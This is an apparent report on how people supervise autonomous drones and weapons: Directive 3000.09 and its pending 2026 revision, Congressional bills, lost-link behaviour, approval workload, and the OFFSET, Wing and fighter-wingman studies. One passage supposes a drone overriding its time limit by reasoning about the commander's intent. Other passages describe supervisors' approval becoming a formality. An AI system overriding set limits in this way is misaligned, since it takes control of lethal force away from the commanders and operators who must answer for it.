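### Intent, rules, limits and lost links

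Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation it should produce. It lets people adapt when the plan fails, much as a goal does in Miller's delegation scheme. If the intent is to open a safe corridor for transport aircraft by 14:30, a pilot can work out that a radar far from the corridor can wait. Software has usually needed the intent spelled out as areas, times and priorities.

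Rules of engagement specify when military units may use force, against whom and with whose permission. They might require visual identification of a target, or a higher commander's approval to attack certain targets. A target can be permitted under these rules and still not be worth attacking given the commander's intent.

Limits of area, time and target type are easier for software to apply, because it can check a position, a clock and a list. The area and time limits depend on each other when targets move. Suppose a commander sees tanks travelling at 30 km/h. Five minutes later they could be anywhere within 2.5 km, an area of about 20 square kilometres. After 20 minutes the radius is 10 km and the area about 314 square kilometres. The drone then has sixteen times as much ground to search, and more opportunity to find something else that looks like a tank.

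Lost-link behaviour is what a drone does when its radio link fails. It might circle until the link returns, fly home, keep searching without using weapons, or carry on with the attack. The choice is awkward because an enemy can cause the failure by jamming the link. This can end the mission if the drones fly home, or cut off the only person who could stop them if they carry on with the attack.

A middle course is to let a weapon finish an attack on a target its operator has already selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that dives into its target, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the link, when the operator could no longer call off the attack.

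### One mission, decision by decision

Suppose the F-16 pilot and four drones have to destroy radars in a valley before transport aircraft pass through. The commander's order covers two types of radar inside a box on the map from 14:00 to 14:30. The pilot may let a drone leave the box to watch something, but not to attack it. Under the rules of engagement, the pilot must approve every attack, and headquarters must also approve any within 500 metres of a hospital. A drone that loses its link waits two minutes and then flies home.

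| Decision | Status | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the valley among the drones and choose routes | Delegated | Intent and area |
| Dodge an incoming missile | Delegated | No time to ask |
| Follow a radar lorry out of the box with a camera | Needs the pilot's consent | Area |
| Attack a listed radar inside the box at 14:10 | Needs the pilot's consent | Rules of engagement |
| Attack a listed radar 300 metres from a hospital | Forbidden unless headquarters and the pilot agree | Rules of engagement |
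| Attack an anti-aircraft gun | Forbidden | Target type |
| Attack a listed radar at 14:35 | Forbidden | Time |
| Choose and attack a target after losing the link | Forbidden | Lost-link behaviour |

The order still doesn't cover whether the pilot's approval of an attack stands if the link fails just afterwards. The enemy could save the radar by jamming the link if the approval lapses, but if it stands, nobody can call off the attack when an ambulance pulls up. The commander has to decide this before take-off, and could, for example, let approvals stand for 30 seconds.

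Intent and limits can also conflict. At 14:31 one radar may still be working, with the transport aircraft minutes away. Attacking it would serve the intent but break the time limit. The pilot can ask the commander for more time, but if the drone could override the limit by reasoning about the intent, the limit would not really constrain it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The standing US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target:

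- **Semi-autonomous:** the weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- **Autonomous:** once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- **Operator-supervised autonomous:** the weapon can do the same, but an operator can step in and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

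The semi-autonomous category roughly matches management by consent, and the operator-supervised one matches management by exception. The match is loose because an operator can select a whole group of targets and leave the timing of each shot to the weapon. The group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

The pilot's four drones are semi-autonomous as long as the pilot selects the targets. If a commander gave the pilot only a ten-second veto, the drones would become operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The directive bars even the most senior field commanders from making that change without specific approval, apart from a few exempt uses. Just Security gives a real example of drones that can do more than they are allowed to. The Altius, made by the American defence company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission alone, but the company's chief executive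 said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack.

The directive's central requirement is that weapons allow people "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Just Security notes that American diplomats defended the lack of a definition in 2016 by arguing that the right level changes with the weapon's environment.

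The rules also require a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or request further input. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and retest it after software changes. Before the weapon enters service, its developers must show that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

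Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews.

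Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment, not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. A drone wingman supervised by a pilot could therefore shoot down a missile on its own without the weapon having gone through senior review.

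### The directive does not require a human in the loop

The directive does not require a human in the loop. It defines weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, and sets out how to get them approved. Many people, including some in the Pentagon, believe it does require one. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

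Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The revision turned a vague review process into a clear procedure. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it was probably meant to tell commanders and project managers they could go ahead. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks of such weapons.

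The official may have been describing practice. Just Security believes the US does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and knows of no report to the contrary, though the Pentagon has never said so directly. But the Pentagon could end that practice by approving such weapons one at a time, without changing the directive.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives little indication of what the update should contain. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, for fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and for rigorous testing.

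The deadline was 3 September. No report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a version without announcing it. Its other plans for autonomous weapons are moving ahead. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan, in a memo of 30 November, to have a new command for uncrewed forces operating by October 2027.

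In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Horowitz saw more continuity than change in the president's order. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's targeting-software project Maven, thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not an overhaul, and warned that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen". Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary with similar worries about compressed testing and limits on the judgment of commanders and operators.

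### What Congress might add

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, cited this in a letter urging Congress to put human oversight of lethal force into law.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would do some of this. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the existing review process into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". People would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

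The draft includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot. Kelly's provision would effectively override the president's order by keeping people involved in decisions to kill, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

The text of the original bill is weaker than that. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (Kelly, 2026) would require that people can supervise a weapon, stop its attack and take manual control if an enemy jams it, but each requirement applies only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that human intervention is not appropriate for a weapon designed to work without a radio link. The bill also sets out how to certify weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision, so it does not ban them.

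Its rules on testing and reporting may matter more. The Pentagon's independent test office would have to certify each such weapon after a mock enemy had tried to jam and deceive it, and testers would have to repeat the tests after any significant software update. The military would also have to report cases in which a weapon selected the wrong target but did not fire. These near misses would give commanders far more evidence of a weapon's reliability than its rare disasters would. However, the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office's funding by two thirds.

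The House committee's version would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to an earlier stage, mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

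### British and Australian wording

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the wording several allies use for human control. Britain's military AI policy of November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", while related British guidance refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". In September 2025, 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at United Nations talks.

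Australia did not join them, and The Cove calls Australia's position "permissive in form". In a 2019 paper for the talks, Australia described a "system of control" that spreads human control across a weapon's design, testing, training and use, instead of relying on one approval before each attack.

A person can exercise judgment before launch, whereas oversight suggests watching the weapon, and control suggests being able to change what it does. But the British phrase "context-appropriate" allows most of the flexibility of the American "appropriate". None of the wordings specifies how long a person must have to decide, or what they must be able to see.

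### When a person should decide

Supporters of human approval for every strike want an identifiable person to make each decision to kill. The *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, makes the related argument that some military decisions are too consequential for machines, however good the machines become. Approval also gives someone a last chance to notice what has changed since the strike was planned. But it requires a working link to the drone, which the enemy will try to jam. It also requires a supervisor with time to answer, and a salvo of missiles may leave only seconds.

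Others argue that a person can exercise enough judgment when authorising the weapon. A commander who knows how it performed in tests, and who sets its targets, area and time limits, has made a real decision. Homing missiles already work partly this way, since nobody approves their final turns. The approach also works when communications are jammed.

The weakness of authorising an attack in advance is that the commander's information goes out of date. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter during the 20 minutes before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one, and it is unclear how far the commander would be responsible if the drones attacked unlawfully. Advance authorisation is easier to defend for a ten-minute flight against warships in open sea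 than for hours of searching over a town.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that both sides focus too much on the drone. Suppose software merges data from many sensors and assigns a target to each of 20 drones. Each drone attacks only its assigned target, so on its own it looks semi-autonomous, but no person selected any of the targets. CSIS would therefore count the assigning software as a weapon system too, and subject it to the directive.

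This follows from the directive's definition, which depends on who selects the target, not on the type of aircraft. Targeting software might escape review because the directive exempts systems "that are not weapon systems". But CSIS would also include any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". That might cover a program that only sorts photographs, and three senior officials could not review every such program. A narrower test would be whether a person still chooses among the targets after the software has finished. Even so, CSIS argues that people can't keep up with the amount of data or the pace of decisions, and that the US should start experimenting with more autonomy now.

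### Many requests at once

Requiring a supervisor to approve every strike offers the most protection in theory, but it works only if the supervisor can judge each request. Experiments on people approving many strikes at once seem to be scarce, but the more requests a supervisor has to handle at once, the less time there is to judge each one.

Suppose the four drones send 20 attack requests in ten minutes, one of them mistaken, and a proper check takes a minute. A pilot who does nothing else can check ten. If the pilot approves the other ten unread, the mistaken attack has a 50% chance of going ahead, even if every check is perfect. Letting those ten lapse would prevent the mistaken attack, but also about half of the sound ones.

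Requiring approval therefore protects people only if the supervisor can leave requests unanswered and commanders accept losing targets as a result. In combat, supervisors are under pressure to approve requests, and software that behaves consistently adds to that pressure by encouraging complacency.

Unlike a pilot alone in a cockpit, a headquarters can add people to check attacks. NOTUS cites reports that the AI model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Checking each attack for ten minutes would take 167 hours of work. Seven people on duty at a time could do that if they never paused, and ten would be busy about 70% of the time. Even a very fast campaign can therefore leave time for real checks if commanders assign enough people.

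More time would not catch every error. Early in the war, a missile hit an Iranian school and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who argues that Maven's targeting software relied on old information. The school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. Someone checking that old record would have seen a military site however long they looked at it. Small Wars Journal (2026) repeats a report that a Maven user needed only four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. Extra steps would have helped little without a second source, such as a recent photograph.

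Directive 3000.09 requires clear displays and trained operators, but sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of weapons per person. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a "temporal minimum" and argues that once a system is in service, the conditions for meaningful oversight "are largely fixed". If so, the Pentagon should test whether supervisors can do their job before it buys the weapon. In a simulator, testers could mix mistaken requests with sound ones at the expected rate and count how many of each the supervisor refuses. If supervisors refuse mistaken requests no more often than sound ones, their approval is a formality. Investigators could look for the same pattern after real missions in the records of target data and operators' actions that Kelly's bill would require.

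## One supervisor for a hundred robots and for a delivery fleet (2017 to 2025)

Directive 3000.09 sets no limit on the number of weapons per person, and DARPA has spent years trying to raise the number of vehicles one person can direct. Its CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) developed software for small groups of uncrewed aircraft whose communications an enemy might jam. In tests in Arizona in 2018, a mission commander gave the aircraft their objectives, and they kept working towards them when communications failed.

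OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which began in 2017, aimed for much larger groups of cheap robots to search several city blocks. Two teams of companies and universities built swarms for it and took part in field exercises at Army training towns. The last exercise, in November 2021, also produced some of the field's few measurements of the workload of a supervisor directing real robots outdoors.

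### Giving orders to a swarm

The team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN used small ground robots costing about $3,600 each and drones costing $750 to $3,900 each. The supervisor, whom the team called the swarm commander, worked out of sight of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, with a symbol for each robot, and the supervisor could turn, shrink or enlarge the model. The developers preferred this to a flat map because a flat map does not show the sides of buildings, where the drones did much of their searching.

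Most orders were plays, which the team called tactics. To search a building, the supervisor could point at it in the model and choose "Surveil". A central program, the dispatcher, looked for nearby robots with the right equipment, such as drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The supervisor could also give the job to a named group or pick each robot by hand. Before a mission, the team combined many plays into a plan with several phases. Typically, the robots first gathered information across the town, then located the main target and secured it. The supervisor started each phase with a signal.

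Each robot planned its own route, and a drone with a low battery could hand its job to a charged one. A drone blocked by other drones tried to find a way out before the supervisor stepped in. Printed tags stood in for enemies, bombs, civilians and clues. When a robot's camera read a tag, software looked up its meaning and triggered the right response. Some tags could "kill" a robot over Bluetooth. A ground robot "killed" this way drove itself to a "medic" if the team had found one, and a "killed" drone flew home.

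The tags made supervision much easier than it would be in a war. With real recognition software, the supervisor would also have to deal with false alarms and doubtful cases. The OFFSET supervisor watched no video, whereas three video feeds were too many for most of Porat and colleagues' operators. The OFFSET team had tried live feeds in earlier exercises but found them of little use because the images were poor and bandwidth was limited.

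In another OFFSET approach, the supervisor's orders did not refer to individual robots. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes an interface on which the supervisor draws where the swarm should concentrate. If one block gets twice the weight of another, the robots try to spend about twice as much time there. They divide the work among themselves, so the same drawing can serve for ten robots or a hundred. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) reports field tests of such commands and argues that they spare the supervisor from managing each robot. The team still planned to test how well a person could direct a swarm this way while doing something else.

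### Half an hour of overload in 17 hours

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They measured the workload of the Raytheon team's two supervisors over 12 shifts at Fort Campbell. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week.

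Sensors recorded the supervisor's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these to estimate separate components of workload, such as mental and physical demand, and combined them into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates reached it. Adams and colleagues report this as 3.2%, although it is 3.1%. At five seconds each, the overload estimates cover about 31 minutes out of 17 hours.

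The paper's abstract nevertheless says that workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Both descriptions are defensible, because overload was brief but occurred in eight of the 12 shifts. It was also very uneven, as these eight shifts show.

| Shift | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
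| 13 November, 14:30 | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | up to 118 | up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 17 November, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18 November, 13:30 (two supervisors) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

The highest share came from a rainy day in a hotel conference room, with only 26 simulated vehicles. The number of vehicles doesn't explain the pattern, although the shifts also differed in supervisor, mission and weather.

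The shift on 16 November gives a better idea of what does. For the first 35 minutes, the team had to keep as many robots as possible moving in front of invited visitors. Supervisors normally waited for blocked drones to get moving again on their own, but with people watching, this supervisor intervened early and at one point issued 14 plays in about a minute. During this period, 16% of the estimates were in overload. The share fell below 5% after the visitors left, even though the team then added 30 simulated vehicles.

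The supervisor was most likely to be overloaded when a lot depended on the next order, so an average of 3% is a poor guide to the most demanding moments.

The scores are also rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a fixed average for visual workload from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. A more crowded display therefore could not raise that part of the score, even though one supervisor considered vision the largest part of the job. Stress seems to have raised the scores. At tense moments, the algorithm put physical workload in the overload range for a supervisor who was hardly exerting themselves. The scores are thus more useful for finding difficult moments than for ruling out an effect of swarm size.

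### The windy shift on 17 November

On 17 November the wind gusted to 28 miles per hour, the strongest the team had faced on a shift. The team planned to begin cautiously with two test flights, but the wireless network connecting the robots kept failing. Each time the team restarted the network, it also had to restart every robot and the dispatcher. At 12:37 the supervisor's display software crashed. At 12:45 the team switched to 30 simulated vehicles, but the supervisor still had trouble getting orders through.

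The longest overload of the exercise lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, between 12:44 and 12:48, when the supervisor had hardly any working vehicles to direct.

The team launched real robots again at about 13:31, and drones of the oldest model began falling almost immediately, probably because of the wind. The display wasn't receiving the robots' positions, so for several minutes the supervisor couldn't order the remaining drones home, though teammates were asking for this. Workload rose again, but the overloads were shorter than the one during the network trouble.

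The supervisors' accounts fit this pattern. One felt "red lined" when the dispatcher could not be trusted to choose vehicles. On some shifts it assigned real and simulated drones indiscriminately, so the supervisor had to pick out the simulated ones by hand. Launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered people working nearby. On another occasion, the supervisor said they were "flying blind" because the positions on the display were at least half a minute old.

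Plays save work only while the software behind them is reliable. When the dispatcher failed, the supervisor had to go back to choosing individual robots from a very large group.

### How many people the swarm needed

Only the supervisor gave orders to the robots, but a team leader chose many of the tasks, such as searching a particular building. Both supervisors said that talking to a teammate added to their workload, especially when that person switched quickly between asking for information and asking for new orders.

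Others set up and restarted the dispatcher, watched for safety problems, and changed batteries after every 10 to 20 minutes of flight. Someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived dead drones. The researcher measuring workload also relayed radio messages to and from the supervisor.

Another OFFSET team divided the work more formally. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles, from a swarm commander to field support staff. The commander set the objectives and changed the plan, while a separate swarm operator directed the robots. "One human" is therefore a fair description only of who used the controls, since the swarm needed other people too.

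The figure of a hundred robots also needs qualifying. On 16 November one supervisor deployed 103 different vehicles, but some were simulated. The number active at once also fell steeply because tags disabled robots soon after launch. Simulated vehicles were easier to direct because they never blocked one another or fell out of the sky.

The largest shift had 190 vehicles available, of which the team used 110, but it had two supervisors, each responsible for half the team's area. The table shows no overload for that shift, but the researchers measured only one supervisor, and the other was responsible for starting the phases of the plan. The supervisor they measured thought sharing the job had lowered the workload. The other felt sharing had increased it, partly because it was hard to tell whose orders had caused something near the boundary between their halves.

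OFFSET is good evidence that a highly trained person with a prepared plan and a support team can direct around a hundred cheap robots. But the OFFSET study did not compare what swarms of different sizes achieved, so it doesn't show how useful the hundredth robot was. In Crandall and Cummings's maze, which did allow such a comparison, people collected no more objects with eight robots than with six.

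### Watching delivery drones over Dallas

Delivery fleets have a simpler task, and the companies that run them have a strong financial reason to need few pilots. At Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, software assigns each order to a drone, which completes the delivery by itself. The pilot watches the airspace and the weather, and can pause operations so that no more drones take off or, in rare cases, order drones to land immediately.

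*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more drones made this job harder. Six Wing pilots supervised simulated deliveries over an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas. Each completed two one-hour sessions on the same day, first with fewer drones in flight and then with more. During each hour, one crewed aircraft came near the drones, then two more did, and finally the weather became too bad to fly. The researchers estimated workload from wearable sensors, this time including an eye tracker, and asked questions to test situation awareness.

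| | 27 drones, 10 bases | 31 drones, 24 bases | 76 drones, 24 bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Estimated workload (0 to 100) | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Pilots' own ratings (0 to 100) | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Awareness questions right | 93% | 93% | 96% |

The numbers of drones are averages. Nearly tripling the number in flight made no overall difference to estimated workload, which never reached the overload threshold of 60, though with more drones it rose slightly late in the period with two crewed aircraft. The pilots mostly watched crewed air traffic rather than the drones. They spent 71% of their time looking at the displays on the one that showed crewed traffic and 24% on Wing's own.

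Adams and colleagues say these results "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft harm a pilot's performance. That is too strong, even setting aside the small sample, because they left the order to land out of the trial, so pilots never had to deal with an individual drone in trouble. Such problems are the most obvious way a larger fleet could create more work. The trial supports only the narrower conclusion that drones needing no individual help add little to the work of monitoring the airspace.

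Practice may also have hidden an effect of fleet size. Every pilot supervised the larger fleet second, and several said the first session had felt harder because they didn't know what to expect. With six people, the trial could easily have missed a modest increase. Wing also supplied the pilots, the simulator and the site, and its staff triggered the simulated aircraft encounters. The funding came through the Universities Space Research Association, but Wing has an obvious interest in the result.

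The most worrying result of the trial is that low workload did not ensure that pilots noticed the most important event, the weather change. Judging by their answers in the first session, four of the six pilots had not paused deliveries two minutes after the change, and three still had not after more than five minutes. Their overall awareness scores don't reflect this because in most periods the right answer was that nothing was about to change. The weather report was a line of coded text on a slide instead of the pilots' usual display, which may explain some of the delay. Pilots did better in the second session, when they knew what was coming.

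Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues followed up this work in *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025). According to their abstract, the number of aircraft had a "small impact on workload", and the task's other visual and mental demands seemed to explain the changes. This conclusion is more careful than the earlier one, but the paper appears to use the same kind of trial with a Wing-style fleet, so it adds little independent support.

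### A model in which each extra drone adds less

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, had already funded research on what a person needs to know to fly several drones. This was project A26 of ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drones for the agency, and its final report was Adams, Uriarte and colleagues (2022), *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements*. ASSURE's *Establish pilot proficiency requirements for multi UAS components* lists open questions about crew size, training, airspace, unreliable communications and the aircraft's autonomy. The project began with tasks in which each vehicle works independently, such as package delivery. These should be among the easiest to expand.

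The Wing researchers used insights from A26 and OFFSET to predict workload before their trial. The standard modelling tool adds the same amount of workload for every drone. They replaced this with a curve that flattens as the fleet grows:

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here *w* is the workload of monitoring *n* drones, *a* is the workload of monitoring one, and *r*, which they set to 0.5, determines how fast workload grows. They reason that people scan a display more efficiently as it shows more items. Going from 29 drones to 76 multiplies workload by 1.18 on this curve, compared with 2.6 if every drone added the same amount.

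Even this gentler curve overestimated workload. The full model, which also included the crewed aircraft and the weather, gave average scores of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, both in the overload range, while the sensors measured about 29. The researchers blamed the modelling tool and the lack of good models for this kind of work.

Julie Adams of Oregon State University is the first author of the OFFSET, A26 and Wing reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be. Her group doesn't assume that large fleets are always manageable, though. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a study of whether one person can safely supervise just four aircraft at a wildfire. The supervisor has to change flight paths to avoid collisions while following radio instructions from the person coordinating all the drones,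 and can miss an instruction when dividing attention between the two.

### Several pilots sharing one fleet

NASA has studied another arrangement, called m:N, in which *m* pilots share responsibility for *N* aircraft. If one pilot gets several requests at once, others can take some of them. Suppose three pilots each handle requests only from their own drones, each request takes two minutes, and each pilot is busy 80% of the time. Under the simple queueing model used earlier for a single supervisor, a request waits eight minutes on average. If the three pilots share all the requests, the average wait falls to about two minutes, because a request waits only when all three are busy.

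But a pilot who takes over an unfamiliar drone first has to find out what it is doing. If that adds 15 seconds to every request, the average wait rises to about six minutes. If it adds 30 seconds, the work takes up all the pilots' time and the queue keeps growing. The benefit of sharing therefore depends on quick handovers, which Porat and colleagues' operators also struggled with.

Research on m:N has examined several parts of this problem:

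- *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* studied whether automation could help operators manage their workload.
- *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures* asked ten people with drone experience how they preferred to divide delivery tasks, and considered the roles of trust and self-confidence. A pilot with too much confidence might keep a drone that a colleague has more time for.
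- *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) simulated the cost of coordinating aircraft among several operators.

None of this points to one safe ratio. Urban Air Mobility News reports that a working group on m:N operations takes a similar view, saying the limit depends on the surrounding air traffic, the size of the area and the person's role. Take-offs, landings and mechanical failures may require handovers. According to Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems*, part of the group was still developing measures of workload, performance and safety in 2025. Without agreed measures, different companies' ratios are hard to compare.

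### What the FAA allows

The FAA's standard rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, lets a pilot fly only one at a time without a waiver. Delivery companies have exceeded that limit under separate approvals. By November 2024, five US companies held certificates to deliver packages in limited areas with pilots sharing aircraft.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their pilot's sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) gives the maximum fleet under a basic permit as 100 aircraft for package delivery, 25 for aerial surveying and 10 for agriculture. These limits apply to a company's operation and don't set how many drones each person may supervise. A company that wanted a larger fleet would need a full certificate, and Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would judge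 plans to fly multiple drones case by case. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) says companies would also have to appoint someone responsible for overall safety and adequate staff training.

The final rule was due on 7 December 2026 but was still under White House review on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Until it takes effect, any ratio above one to one depends on individual approvals.

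The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some areas. This rule could affect supervisors more than the fleet limits would. Wing's pilots spent most of their time watching a display of aircraft that broadcast their position, and the others would not appear on it. Ryan adds that government auditors found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

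### What drives workload, if not the number of vehicles

The number of vehicles matters mainly through how often each one needs a person. Suppose each of *n* vehicles needs help *a* times an hour, and *b* other events an hour need attention regardless of fleet size, such as storms and radio calls. If each takes *T* minutes, the supervisor is busy for this many minutes in every hour:

T × (n × a + b)

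If 76 drones each need help once in ten hours of flight, and each request takes two minutes, the supervisor is busy for 15 minutes an hour, not counting other events. If each drone needs help once an hour, the work takes 152 minutes an hour, which is impossible for one person. At that rate, even 29 drones would take 58 minutes. In the Wing trial *a* was practically zero, so changing *n* unsurprisingly had little effect.

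OFFSET had a low *a* as long as the dispatcher and the network worked. When they failed, the supervisor had to choose vehicles by hand, work out where they were and answer teammates' questions. These tasks caused the 4-minute overload, while almost nothing was flying. For the same reason, the wildfire supervisor may struggle with four aircraft, since each may need a new flight path while the supervisor is also attending to the radio.

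A regulator that wants to limit supervisors' workload should therefore ask how often each drone needs help from a person and how many could need it at once. A cap of 100 drones is easier to enforce, but it treats a fleet that rarely needs help the same as one that needs it constantly. Companies could use their flight records to show how often each drone needs help. Finding out how many could need it at once requires a test in which the network fails or many drones need help together, since months of normal deliveries may include no such case.

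Reducing *a* also has a drawback. A supervisor who gets fewer requests has less practice in stepping in and spends more of the job waiting for something rare. Half of Wing's pilots took more than five minutes to react to a weather change in their first session, when fewer than half as many drones were in flight as in the second.

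## Fighter pilots, drone wingmen and the war in Ukraine (2019 to 2026)

Unlike Wing's pilots, a pilot directing Collaborative Combat Aircraft also has their own aircraft to fly, perhaps while someone is trying to shoot it down. The US Air Force has ordered two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, and Trevithick reports that the service wants at least 500 of these drones by 2032. It is unclear how many each pilot will direct.

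### What the pilot orders and what the drone works out

The Air Force has mostly explored using touchscreen tablets to give drones orders from the cockpit. Navy F-35 pilots also used tablets to direct simulated CCAs, according to NextGen Defense. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* describes a test in which an F-22 pilot ordered a drone to fly a combat air patrol, that is, to guard a stretch of sky against enemy aircraft. The software has to turn that order into a course, an altitude and a series of turns.

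Calibre Defence's *Skunk Works shows airborne battle management of AI pilots* reports that the Air Force's scientific advisers want CCAs to take high-level directions and carry them out alone. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* predicts that pilots will assign missions that planners have prepared in advance, much like sports plays. In one of its examples, a flight leader meets more enemy fighters than expected. She orders the drones to jam and harass them while the crewed jets pull back to regroup.

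The pilot also has to know which software is flying the drone. Two packages are competing for the job, and each has flown both designs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. One YFQ-44A, the test version of Anduril's drone, flew under two systems in a single flight. Two drones that look identical could therefore respond differently to the same order, and experience with one might be a poor guide to the other.

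The Air Force intends to leave the decision to fire with a person. In January 2025 Major General Joseph Kunkel, its director of force design, said that fully autonomous drones would "not be compliant with the American way of war". Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to make that decision, so this is the Air Force's own choice.

### Three drones against four enemy aircraft

Some of the most detailed public figures on a fighter pilot's workload when directing drones come from a computer model. In *Reshaping Airpower*, Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020) built the model from videos of an Air Force simulator study called Autonomy for Air Combat Missions (ATACM). Nine former military pilots each flew four engagements against four enemy aircraft, directing three drones while flying their own fighter. They had ten minutes before a friendly bomber arrived and became a target. Their orders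 to the drones ranged from "turn left" to "attack target".

The model scores each task's demands on sight, hearing, thought and movement, and combines the scores of tasks that overlap. A total above 60 means the pilot has more to do than they can do well. Andrews and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated missions and used 30 of them to calculate average workload. They compared the results with those from a version in which the fighter fought alone.

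| | With three drones | Fighter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average workload | 42.3 | 33.8 |
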